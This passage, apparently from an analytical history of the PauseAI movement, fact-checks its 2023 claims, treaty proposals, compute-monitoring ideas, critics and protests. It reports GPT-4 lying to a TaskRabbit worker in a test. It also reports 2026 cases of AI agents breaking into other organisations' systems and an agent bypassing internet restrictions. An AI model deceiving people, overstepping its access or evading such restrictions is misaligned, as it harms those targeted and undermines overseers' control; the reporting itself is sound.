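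The wording of the question also affected the answers. Another group of respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause the same outcomes for any reason, and their median was 5 per cent. The two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted himself, but the gap suggests that the estimates are rough impressions that depend on the phrasing.

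Another question in the survey supports PauseAI better. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad effect. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent, although the median was 5 per cent and a quarter gave it zero. The phrase "nearly half of the researchers who replied" would have been accurate.

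Nobody knows what the 83 per cent who did not reply would have answered. People with strong views on the future of AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, which could have raised the share of extreme answers at both ends. A survey by the same group in 2016 had also found a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated the survey with researchers who had published in six venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The question about control again produced the higher median, 10 per cent. This much larger sample supports the rough size of PauseAI's figure, but the doubt about who replies remains.

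The comparison with an aeroplane is weaker than the figure. A passenger would do well to heed half of the engineers because they estimate the risk of a crash from tests, known failure rates and the record of millions of flights. AI researchers had no comparable evidence. The Brussels placard went further than the release by leaving out the researchers and presenting the guess of half of them as the actual risk.

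### The opinion poll

PauseAI also wrote that a recent American survey "shows" that more than 60 per cent of the public supports a pause. The Dutch version uses the more cautious "lijkt" ("seems"). Neither version names the pollster, but it was most likely YouGov, which asked about the subject several times in April 2023. In its 3 April poll of more than 20,000 American adults, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13 per cent opposed it. In other YouGov polls that month, with different wordings, support ranged from 58 to 61 per cent.

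Before asking its question of 3 April, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause. This wording encouraged agreement, because most respondents would have had no settled opinion and were hearing only one side. In the same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a more neutral question to about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. "More than 60 per cent" accurately reflected some of the polling and was too high for the rest, but supporters far outnumbered opponents in every version of the question.

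YouGov asked about a six-month pause, but PauseAI wanted one that would last until AI was safe. Some people who would accept a short pause might reject one without an end date, and the polls cannot show how many.

### The executives and GPT-4

PauseAI quoted four rich men from the technology industry to show that the leaders of AI companies were afraid too. Altman did write that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but that was on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Musk did say in April 2023 that AI had the potential for "civilizational destruction", but PauseAI left out his comment that the probability might be small, though not trivial.

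PauseAI misquotes Bill Gates as saying, "AI could decide that humans are a threat." In a March 2023 essay, Gates asked whether a machine could decide this, answered "possibly", and added that recent advances had made the problem no more urgent than before. He also told Reuters in April that he did not think a pause by one group would solve anything, which made him a poor choice to quote at a protest for a pause.

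PauseAI said that Microsoft owned 50 per cent of OpenAI. Press reports in early 2023 put the stake at 49 per cent, and Microsoft later said that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of the profits. PauseAI also called Jaan Tallinn the lead investor in Anthropic. Tallinn, who said that nobody he had met in AI laboratories put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1 per cent, had led the company's first large funding round in 2021, but others had since invested far more. Anthropic announced a new $450 million round, led by another investor, on the day of the Brussels protest.

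The release's figure of more than 27,000 signatures on the open letter is correct. Its claim that these came "mostly" from AI researchers and technology leaders is very probably wrong, because anybody could sign on the institute's website.

The claim about university entrance exams is the fairest of the claims about GPT-4. The American SAT has no pass mark, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored better than 93 per cent of test takers in reading and writing and 89 per cent in mathematics. PauseAI was wrong to date the achievement to March 2023, because the older GPT-3.5 had already beaten 87 per cent in reading and writing and 70 per cent in mathematics, according to OpenAI's figures. The old forecast had therefore failed earlier than PauseAI thought, which supports its argument that progress was outrunning expectations.

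The "verbal IQ of 155" appears to come from Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist who gave ChatGPT part of a standard intelligence test and described the result in *Scientific American* that March. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5, so the score may not belong to GPT-4. Roivainen himself thought the test missed something, because ChatGPT could not work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The "23 languages" are probably a garbled version of a result from OpenAI, which had tested GPT-4 in 26 languages and found that in 24 of them it did better than GPT-3.5 did in English.

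PauseAI was more restrained about hacking, writing that GPT-4 could not effectively hack or write viruses. OpenAI's testers had similarly found that the model could spot some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

The claim that GPT-4 "can deceive people" refers to a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined the model before its release. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its working notes that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. But a researcher had operated the browser for it, and in the same tests the center found GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. The episode showed that GPT-4 could lie to complete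 a task, but it was not evidence that the model would set out to deceive anyone unprompted.

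## What PauseAI demanded

The Brussels press release got several facts wrong, but it also contained the argument PauseAI has made ever since. PauseAI argued that AI companies were in a race to the bottom and that none would give up its position voluntarily, so governments had to impose a pause. A government that did this alone would hold back its own country while others carried on, so governments had to meet and agree to pause together. PauseAI's first demand was therefore a summit.

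### From the race to a summit

PauseAI later called the rivalry between countries a prisoner's dilemma in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page of replies to objections. In that game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A country that keeps developing AI gets the benefits itself, while everyone shares the risk. A treaty helps only if countries lose more by breaking it than they gain. PauseAI accepted this and wrote that economic sanctions might be enough, but that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases".

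Whether countries face this dilemma depends on what their governments believe. A government that expected the race to kill its own citizens would have no reason to continue once its rivals had stopped, and would need only proof that they had. If PauseAI persuaded more governments of the danger, its treaty would depend less on punishment and more on verification.

On 7 June 2023 the British government announced that it would host an AI summit in the autumn. The next day, in a press release for a demonstration in London, PauseAI (2023) asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to make a pause the summit's priority. It also asked him to halt AI development before then, because autumn might be too late, and called a pause by Britain and the United States alone "a huge step". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no country will stop by itself, but most of the leading laboratories were in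 those two countries, so together they could have stopped much of the race.

PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* describes a summit as the group's original main goal and places the British announcement of one "just 5 weeks" after its first protest. By PauseAI's own dates, the announcement came 19 days after the first London protest and 15 days after the Brussels one. The wording also implies that the protests had some influence on the government, but there is no good evidence that they did.

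After a summit was promised, PauseAI set out what it wanted the meeting to produce. For its international protest of 21 October, PauseAI (2023) asked policymakers to forbid companies to build a superintelligence. It wanted the rules to apply before training began, because once a new capability exists, its spread is hard to control. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already called a pause "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls". For 1 November, PauseAI (2023) demanded an "immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development". The governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration instead, and early in 2024 PauseAI wrote that it needed "an actual binding treaty".

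PauseAI cited two precedents, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants. Both show that summits can lead to binding bans. But they dealt with particular chemicals, and manufacturers could sell substitutes for many of them. A company that gives up its next AI model has no comparable substitute to sell. PauseAI also suggested that delegates study neural networks and the risks of superintelligence before the summit and for a few days during it, then negotiate the treaty.

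### The article in *Time*

The idea of a treaty predated the change in wording. In their article for *Time* in the summer of 2023, Barten and Meindertsma called the autumn summit a fitting moment to sign one. They presented a choice between pausing at a safe level and relying on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act according to human values.

Barten and Meindertsma doubted that alignment would work even in principle, because people do not agree on values. Sam Altman, for example, might want something quite different from a superintelligence than a textile worker in Bangladesh would. They added that engineers could not even reliably give existing models the goals they intended. They also argued that trial and error, the usual way to solve hard technical problems, fails when the first error could be disastrous.

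Under PauseAI's proposal, governments would prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation in a training run and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, for example, regulators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level after three years to hold capabilities where they were.

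The United States and Britain could act first, at short notice, and a treaty would follow. Barten and Meindertsma warned against leaving China out of the summit. In the long run, governments would make sure that new consumer hardware could not be used for large-scale training.

PauseAI set strict conditions for ending the pause. Researchers would have to solve alignment "decisively", and someone would also have to settle how to combine humanity's different values and how to limit unforeseen side effects. People have argued for centuries over the political question of how to combine values. If a pause had to last until they agreed, it could continue even after the technical problem was completely solved.

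### The written proposal

PauseAI published its full programme on its website as the PauseAI Proposal. The announcement for October 2023 already referred readers to it, and the group revised it several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations, with an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

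Like PauseAI, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had supported an AI organisation similar to the IAEA, according to the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023). PauseAI's agency would have had more power than the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds but does not decide whether a country may build a reactor. PauseAI wanted its agency to approve large training runs in advance and to approve each model again before release.

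Under PauseAI's proposal, a company could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be "guaranteed". A system counted as more powerful if it had more than $10^{12}$ parameters, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, individual additions or multiplications by a chip), or if developers expected its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, so a company that repeated that training run would probably have broken the rule.

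Smaller training runs above a certain size would also have needed the agency's approval, and PauseAI gave one billion parameters as an example. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. University groups and hobbyists train models of that size, so an agency that took the example literally would have spent much of its time on systems that are not considered dangerous. PauseAI exempted narrow AI, such as programs that recognise cancer in medical images.

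The clause requiring a guarantee is the hardest to apply, and PauseAI did not explain what would count as one. Engineers use records of past failures to estimate how often bridges and aircraft fail, and they accept a very low rate rather than guarantee that none will. PauseAI acknowledged that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, in which case it said nobody should ever train such AI systems. It also wanted even controllable systems to be under "strong democratic control", because a superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country.

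For models that had passed this stage, PauseAI wanted the agency to permit release only after tests had found no dangerous capabilities. Independent experts would run these tests by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system do harm. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none, since the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. PauseAI acknowledged this, writing that relying fully on evaluations was not enough.

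Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", PauseAI asked governments to ban training on copyrighted material and to hold developers liable for crimes committed with their systems. It defended the copyright ban partly as a way to slow progress towards superintelligence. The ban would have affected nearly every large model, because much of their training text is copyrighted. It might also have favoured the richest companies, which could afford licences. The liability clause was meant to give developers a reason to make their models safe. It would have gone further than the law does for most products, whose makers are not liable for crimes committed with them.

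### How inspectors could check a limit on computing power

A limit on computation is of little use unless outsiders can tell when somebody breaks it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, which a team of volunteers compiled for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, starts from the amount of equipment involved. By its figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this. An A100 can perform up to about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, and if a training run achieves a third of that, the chips would reach PauseAI's limit after

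$\frac{10^{25}}{25{,}000 \times 10^{14}} = 4 \times 10^{6}$ seconds,

or about 46 days. A company would struggle to hide so many chips, with their electricity supply and cooling, for that long.

Few companies can make such chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them, TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the market for the memory they need. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. The chips are also so specialised that governments could monitor them with little effect on ordinary computers.

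PauseAI wanted governments to start by requiring chip designers to install firmware (software built into the chip) that stops the chip after a set number of cycles unless its owner has a licence. A licensing body would issue the licences and hold the cryptographic keys. Governments would also list every company and data centre that already owns AI chips, so that those chips could get the new firmware later. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. PauseAI says this method is accurate to within tens of kilometres.

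Inspectors would need other evidence too, because owners could tamper with the chips. PauseAI listed ten methods from a research paper, with the weaknesses of each. Satellites can spot a data centre's heat unless the site is underground or camouflaged. Power use reveals a large training run unless other heavy industry masks it. Customs records miss chips that a country makes at home, and inspections need the host's consent. Whistleblowers have to know something and be willing to report it. Together these methods would make a large secret training run risky, but a determined state might still manage one.

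PauseAI was too optimistic when it wrote that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built" because ASML can reportedly switch its machines off remotely. Switching them off would stop the production of new chips but leave existing ones running. PauseAI also noted that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, though many of the chips are faulty. In 2025 it separately demanded that ASML sell only to customers who accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

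### How the wording changed

In early 2024, PauseAI summarized its proposal on its website as a temporary pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, a ban on copyrighted training data and liability for model makers. In the version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 in the headline with "the most powerful general AI systems". The full text of that version kept the clauses on copyright and liability, but by January 2026 the website's one-line summary mentioned only the pause.

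| Date | Text | What should stop | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels press release | AI development, "until we are sufficiently prepared" | Governments hold a summit |
| June 2023 | London press release | More powerful and dangerous systems | Britain and the US pause first, then the summit |
| October 2023 | International protest | The building of a superintelligence | Laws and hardware restrictions before training |
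| Early 2024 | Seoul summit page | Frontier AI development | A binding treaty |
| October 2024 | Proposal | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A treaty signed by all UN members |
| February 2025 | Proposal | The most powerful general AI systems | A fast treaty process without single-country vetoes |

PauseAI's new headline kept the limits of $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{25}$ FLOPs but replaced "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4" with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent, so this limit was effectively unchanged. By February 2025 several companies had released models that beat this score, including some that anybody could download. Neither version of the proposal contains a rule for models that already exceeded the limit.

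The proposed route to a treaty changed more. PauseAI had lost faith in the summits, which had produced nothing binding, and feared that ordinary treaty-making would take years. In the 2025 version, it called for a new process that would involve both the United States and China and that no single country could block. But it also called for "buy-in from all countries", which is hard to reconcile with denying each country a veto.

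By April 2026 the agency was called the AI Safety Agency, and PauseAI (2026) had added a second kind of veto. A large enough coalition of countries could block the release of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values its makers gave it. This partly answers the question in the *Time* article about whose values a superintelligence would follow. The veto would also make release very difficult, because countries that disagree about values could all find something to object to.

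### Objections and replies

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a debate on whether to push for a pause. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists a contribution by Holly Elmore defending campaigning to the public. The organisers could not find anyone to argue for the open letter's six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. This criticism did not apply to PauseAI's proposed pause, which had no fixed end, but people criticised that proposal for other reasons.

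David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, complained that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that had no details. He also thought that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one. PauseAI's work on chips and data centres answers this second objection fairly well for the largest models of the next few years. It is a weaker answer for later models, because PauseAI itself expected that someone would eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer.

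For that period, PauseAI suggested considering limits on the publication of more efficient algorithms and slowing the improvement of chips. In 2024 it compared the first measure to the ban on illegal pornography, and by 2026 it cited biosecurity as a precedent. A pause that began with a handful of companies could end in censorship of computer science and slower computers for everybody. These may be the largest drawbacks of a long pause, but PauseAI covered them in only two short points at the end of its proposal.

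Daniel Tan raised a related problem on the Forum after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Tan argued that PauseAI had assumed progress came from training bigger models, while developers were increasingly getting better results by giving models more computation when they answer. A limit on training does not restrict that computation. Chip licences could, because it also takes place in data centres, but PauseAI would then have to restrict the everyday use of AI as well as its development.

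Other critics feared that a pause would help the least careful developers. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded by people worried about AI risk, and less cautious companies could catch up while the three paused. PauseAI replied that this would be a fair concern if the pause had a fixed length, but that its own proposal would also prevent anyone from building an unsafe system afterwards. That reply depends on everyone obeying. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and companies' safety policies, describes how, under a rule with loopholes, people who worry about the risk drop out of AI development and people who worry less race ahead.

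PauseAI shared this fear. It said that a badly enforced international pause, or a national pause that let worse actors get ahead, might be worse than no pause. Its remedy was to be "consistent and clear in our communications", which is not much protection against a bad compromise. The proposal also urges individual countries, especially the United States, to pause "right now". PauseAI could reconcile this with its warning about national pauses by pointing out that nearly all leading companies were American, but a pause in almost any other country would do little except remove that country from the race.

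Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause, worried about hardware overhang, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause. Companies could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing performance available at a given price doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only about 15 per cent more after six months. The problem is therefore much more serious for PauseAI's pause than for the open letter's six-month one.

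PauseAI called this "a serious concern". It replied that it also wanted to pause improvements in the relevant hardware, and that the pause should last until researchers knew how to build safe AI on the more advanced chips. With such a method, a sudden jump in computing power would be much less dangerous. But governments might lift the pause because voters or companies had grown tired of it, and the overhang would then be as bad as Belrose feared.

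PauseAI also addressed Nick Bostrom's worry that concern about AI might one day grow so strong that all AI development became taboo. Biologists' 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended the following year, when the work resumed under safety guidelines, but bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. In response to this worry, PauseAI stated in advance that development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe" AI. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, so this condition would make a permanent ban more likely.

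Researchers might also need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI therefore proposed that regulators could approve some training runs, and suggested, as a last resort, that people might use other technologies to make themselves more intelligent. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a later essay about PauseAI, predicted that the companies would get a seat on the panel approving these runs, forbid everyone else's research and continue their own in the name of safety.

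Many of these objections are weaker against a conditional pause, which some writers on the Forum preferred. Regulators would let development continue until a system passed an agreed threshold of risk, then halt it. Barten's Existential Risk Observatory later moved toward this position. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes PauseAI's treaty as politically unpalatable to many people, since the missing steps to human-level AI may still take a long time. A conditional pause would be easier to win support for, but somebody has to notice the threshold in time, and Meindertsma's main reason for haste was that nobody could predict what the next model could do.

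### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

For a march in London on 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly back a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. It had made a similar request in October 2023, reasoning that an executive who is afraid to stop alone can still say he would stop if the others did.

The same month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. PauseAI had said that a company in a race would behave this way.

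Companies then halted some training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company had begun a wider pause, halting training and testing in which its most capable models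 use tools.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry and seeking global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Amodei asked for slower development, whereas PauseAI wanted a halt.

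These events count against the simplest version of PauseAI's argument, since two companies stopped some work without waiting for their rivals. But they did so after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers, the halts lasted weeks rather than years, and the companies decided for themselves what to halt and when to resume. The rest of the industry did not stop, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September halt.

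Governments remained further from PauseAI's position than some of the companies did. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). PauseAI attributes such resistance to a lack of public pressure. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she could not act without public support.

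The talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came closer to what PauseAI had asked for than anything at the summits, because they involved the two countries it considered crucial. Elmore had argued in *Pause World* that even a treaty between those two alone would remove much of the pressure to build recklessly. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further dialogue, but announced no limit on training.

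## Protests from June to November 2023

PauseAI protested for these demands on nine days between June and November 2023, beginning with a vigil in New York and ending outside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nobody seems to have published a head count for any of the protests. The best evidence of their size is Meindertsma's remark around the end of the year that the largest so far had drawn perhaps 20 people. Most other information comes from PauseAI or the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied Australian group that advertised PauseAI's protests and reported on some of them afterwards.

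| Date | Place | What PauseAI asked for | Reported turnout | Who reported that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | United Nations, New York | Governments should organise a summit | None | PauseAI |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | Sunak should halt AI development and put a pause first at the summit | None | PauseAI |
| 16 June | Convention centre, Melbourne | Australia should take the lead on a pause | "Several activists" | Allied campaign |
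| 29 June | Office for AI, London | Britain should pause by itself | None | PauseAI |
| 13 and 18 July | Foreign Office, London | The UN Security Council should pause the largest training runs | None | Allied campaign |
| 11 August | Wijnhaven, The Hague | The Dutch government should act on AI risk | None | Allied campaign |
| 21 October | Nine places announced, in eight countries | Governments should forbid superintelligence | None | Allied campaign |
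| 1 November | Bletchley Park | An immediate and indefinite pause | None | Local newspaper |

### The vigil in New York and the extinction statement

On Saturday 3 June, volunteers planned to hold a candlelight vigil outside the United Nations headquarters from 7.30 to 9 pm. PauseAI called the vigil "one of hope" and asked governments in general to organise a summit. Most of its press release repeated the Brussels text, including the misquotation of Bill Gates and the claim about GPT-4's IQ. PauseAI lists the vigil among its past protests, but no other account of it seems to exist.

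The release did not mention the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published on Tuesday 30 May, although it would have helped PauseAI more than anything the release quoted. In that single sentence, Altman, Hassabis and others called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement was 22 words long, as The Next Web noted in *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023), and its signatories also included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the musician Grimes.

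The Center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about most other things could sign it. The signers agreed that the risk deserved attention, but not on what to do about it. Some reporters read more into the statement. According to Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), the experts had said it was "time to impose limits" on AI, but the sentence they signed does not call for any.

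According to an essay in Gizmodo, none of the scenarios in circulation set out a specific path to extinction. The Center listed eight kinds of risk on its website, including manipulation of the news and support for oppressive regimes. The essay argued that, apart from the use of AI in weapons, it was unclear how any of these could end the human species, and that the people making the claim had to explain it. This is a fair objection. The signatures showed that many well-informed people were worried, which is a reason to look into the matter, but they did not show how a disaster would happen. The essay also complained that the warnings left people alarmed with nothing to do. PauseAI did offer people something to do, though its press releases did not explain the path to extinction any better.

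PauseAI first used the statement in its press release for the Parliament Square protest on 8 June, writing that "virtually all AI labs" had signed and naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This was inaccurate because the signatories were individuals, not companies, and the three laboratories did not include Meta, another leading developer. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought such fears were overblown and did not sign.

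PauseAI was more careful about what followed from the statement. It admitted that the heads of the laboratories wanted something other than a pause, and quoted OpenAI's view that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". PauseAI accepted the executives' view of the danger but rejected their remedy. That is reasonable, because people who profit from a technology have an obvious reason to oppose a ban and little reason to exaggerate its dangers. Some critics, including the Dutch digital rights groups, thought the companies did have a reason to exaggerate.

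The volunteers reused the June text without checking it much. For the Melbourne protest on 16 June, they again wrote that experts had signed the statement "last week", although it had been published 17 days earlier, on 30 May. On 29 June they wrote that the experts had signed it "earlier this month".

All three releases in London and Melbourne also said that AI safety researchers, when surveyed, had put the risk of human extinction at between 2 and 98 per cent, with an average of 30. The figures come from a 2021 survey that was probably also the source of Stewart's slogan in May. It asked about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because of too little safety research or because AI systems did not do what their makers intended. That includes extinction, but respondents could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive but lose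 control.

By the summer, the statement was central to Barten and Meindertsma's case. They opened their article in *Time* by claiming that the existential risks of AI were "now widely recognized", citing the statement, the UN Secretary-General's agreement and the British prime minister's concern.

### Did the protests influence the British summit?

The British government announced on Wednesday 7 June that it would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. PauseAI had been asking for a summit since 19 May and was due to protest in Parliament Square the next day. Its website still says it organised that protest "to demand a summit to pause AI development". Either the volunteers called the protest for that purpose and had to change their request at a day's notice, or they copied the line from their announcements in May. If they had to change it, they did not know the summit was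 coming, so they were not in touch with the officials preparing it.

The only evidence that the protests had any influence is the order of events. Two people protested outside DeepMind on the first day in London, and the Brussels protest targeted Microsoft and the European institutions. No British minister or official is known to have mentioned either protest.

There is better evidence that Sunak called the summit for other reasons. The government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April, almost four weeks before the first protest. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. A week later, he responded to the extinction statement by saying the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, called the summit Sunak's own brainchild, an attempt to make Britain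 a major player in AI and to secure himself a political legacy.

Somebody in Downing Street may have read Politico's article about Brussels and found the idea useful, but there is no evidence of this. The summit's programme also suggests that PauseAI had little influence, since Matt Clifford, who organised the summit for Sunak, had ruled out the one thing the group wanted from it.

In June the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, told its supporters that the summit was widely seen as a positive step, but that the warm welcome given to Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and police forces, had "raised many eyebrows".

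### Melbourne and the Office for AI

The Melbourne protest on Friday 16 June was timed to Sam Altman's talk at the city's convention centre that afternoon. PauseAI (2023) planned two shifts, from 1.30 to 3 pm for the arriving audience and from 4.30 pm for people leaving. Protesters could also have attended the talk, since membership of the organisation that issued the tickets was free at the time. They asked the Australian government to take the lead on a pause and to press for one at the British summit. Samoylov (2023), in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, reported that Michael Huang had organised the protest and that "several activists" took part. Nik Samoylov, who ran the Campaign for AI Safety and was a sympathetic source, called the protest "powerful". The campaign used the same word for the demonstrations at University College London in May and at the Foreign Office in July, so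 it doesn't indicate how large any of them were.

On Thursday 29 June volunteers planned to gather for two hours outside the Office for AI, the unit of the British government responsible for AI policy. The government had just put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of its taskforce. Hogarth had written an article for the *Financial Times* called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which appeared in April, though PauseAI dated it to May. Sunak had written on Twitter that the taskforce would also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". PauseAI's complaint, more specific this time, was that the prime minister and his appointee wanted opposite things. Unlike most of PauseAI's claims that summer, this one did not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction.

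That day PauseAI asked for a pause in Britain alone, which it said would set a precedent and make a global pause "far more likely". This was a change of argument, since PauseAI had called for a summit because no country wanted to pause first. Two weeks after the Office for AI protest, it again said that nations compete just as companies do and that only global measures would work. Its only argument for treating Britain as a special case was the number of AI safety experts there. They would have helped to write safety rules, but would not have reduced the disadvantage to Britain of pausing while other countries carried on.

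### The Foreign Office and the Security Council

As president of the United Nations Security Council in July 2023, Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI for 18 July, chaired by the foreign secretary, James Cleverly. PauseAI therefore protested outside the Foreign Office on Thursday 13 July and again on the day of the meeting, for an hour each time. It cancelled a third protest, planned for 18 July at the UN in New York. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) later confirmed that advocates had gathered outside the Foreign Office on both days, but did not say how many.

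PauseAI asked the UN Security Council to impose a global pause on the largest AI training runs, and described it as one of the very few bodies in which countries could form a treaty for a pause. The Council does not normally make treaties, but it can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, which is in some ways a stronger power. In 2004 it set a precedent for a general rule about a dangerous technology by requiring all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, had the most to lose from a pause.

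PauseAI also criticized Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador who presided over the Council that month, for saying at a press conference that AI "is not itself an actor". PauseAI took this as proof of a lack of technical expertise "typical among government officials". One sentence is weak evidence for that, and Woodward may only have meant that people remain responsible for what machines do. The criticism was also a strange way to address a ministry whose help PauseAI wanted.

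The release for 18 July was almost identical. Its page lists PauseAI's contact as "Alistair Steward", presumably Alistair Stewart, who had organised the first protests in London. Volunteers were due to gather at 4.30 pm in London, an hour and a half after the Council began meeting in New York. The Council heard from Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. The Council adopted nothing, and PauseAI did not return to the Security Council in its later protests that year.

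### The Hague, 11 August

The first PauseAI protest in the Netherlands took place on Friday 11 August, twelve weeks after the first one in London. In June Samoylov had told his readers to expect a Dutch protest on 12 July, with details "coming soon". The volunteers in London held theirs on 13 July, but the Dutch one was delayed by a month. The organisers do not seem to have explained the delay. The fall of the Dutch cabinet on 7 July, in a dispute over asylum, may have contributed to it.

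Because the cabinet had fallen, ministers in August were serving only as caretakers until the November election. The House of Representatives was in recess until September. A caretaker government is not supposed to start controversial new policy, so even a minister who agreed with the protesters could have done little for months.

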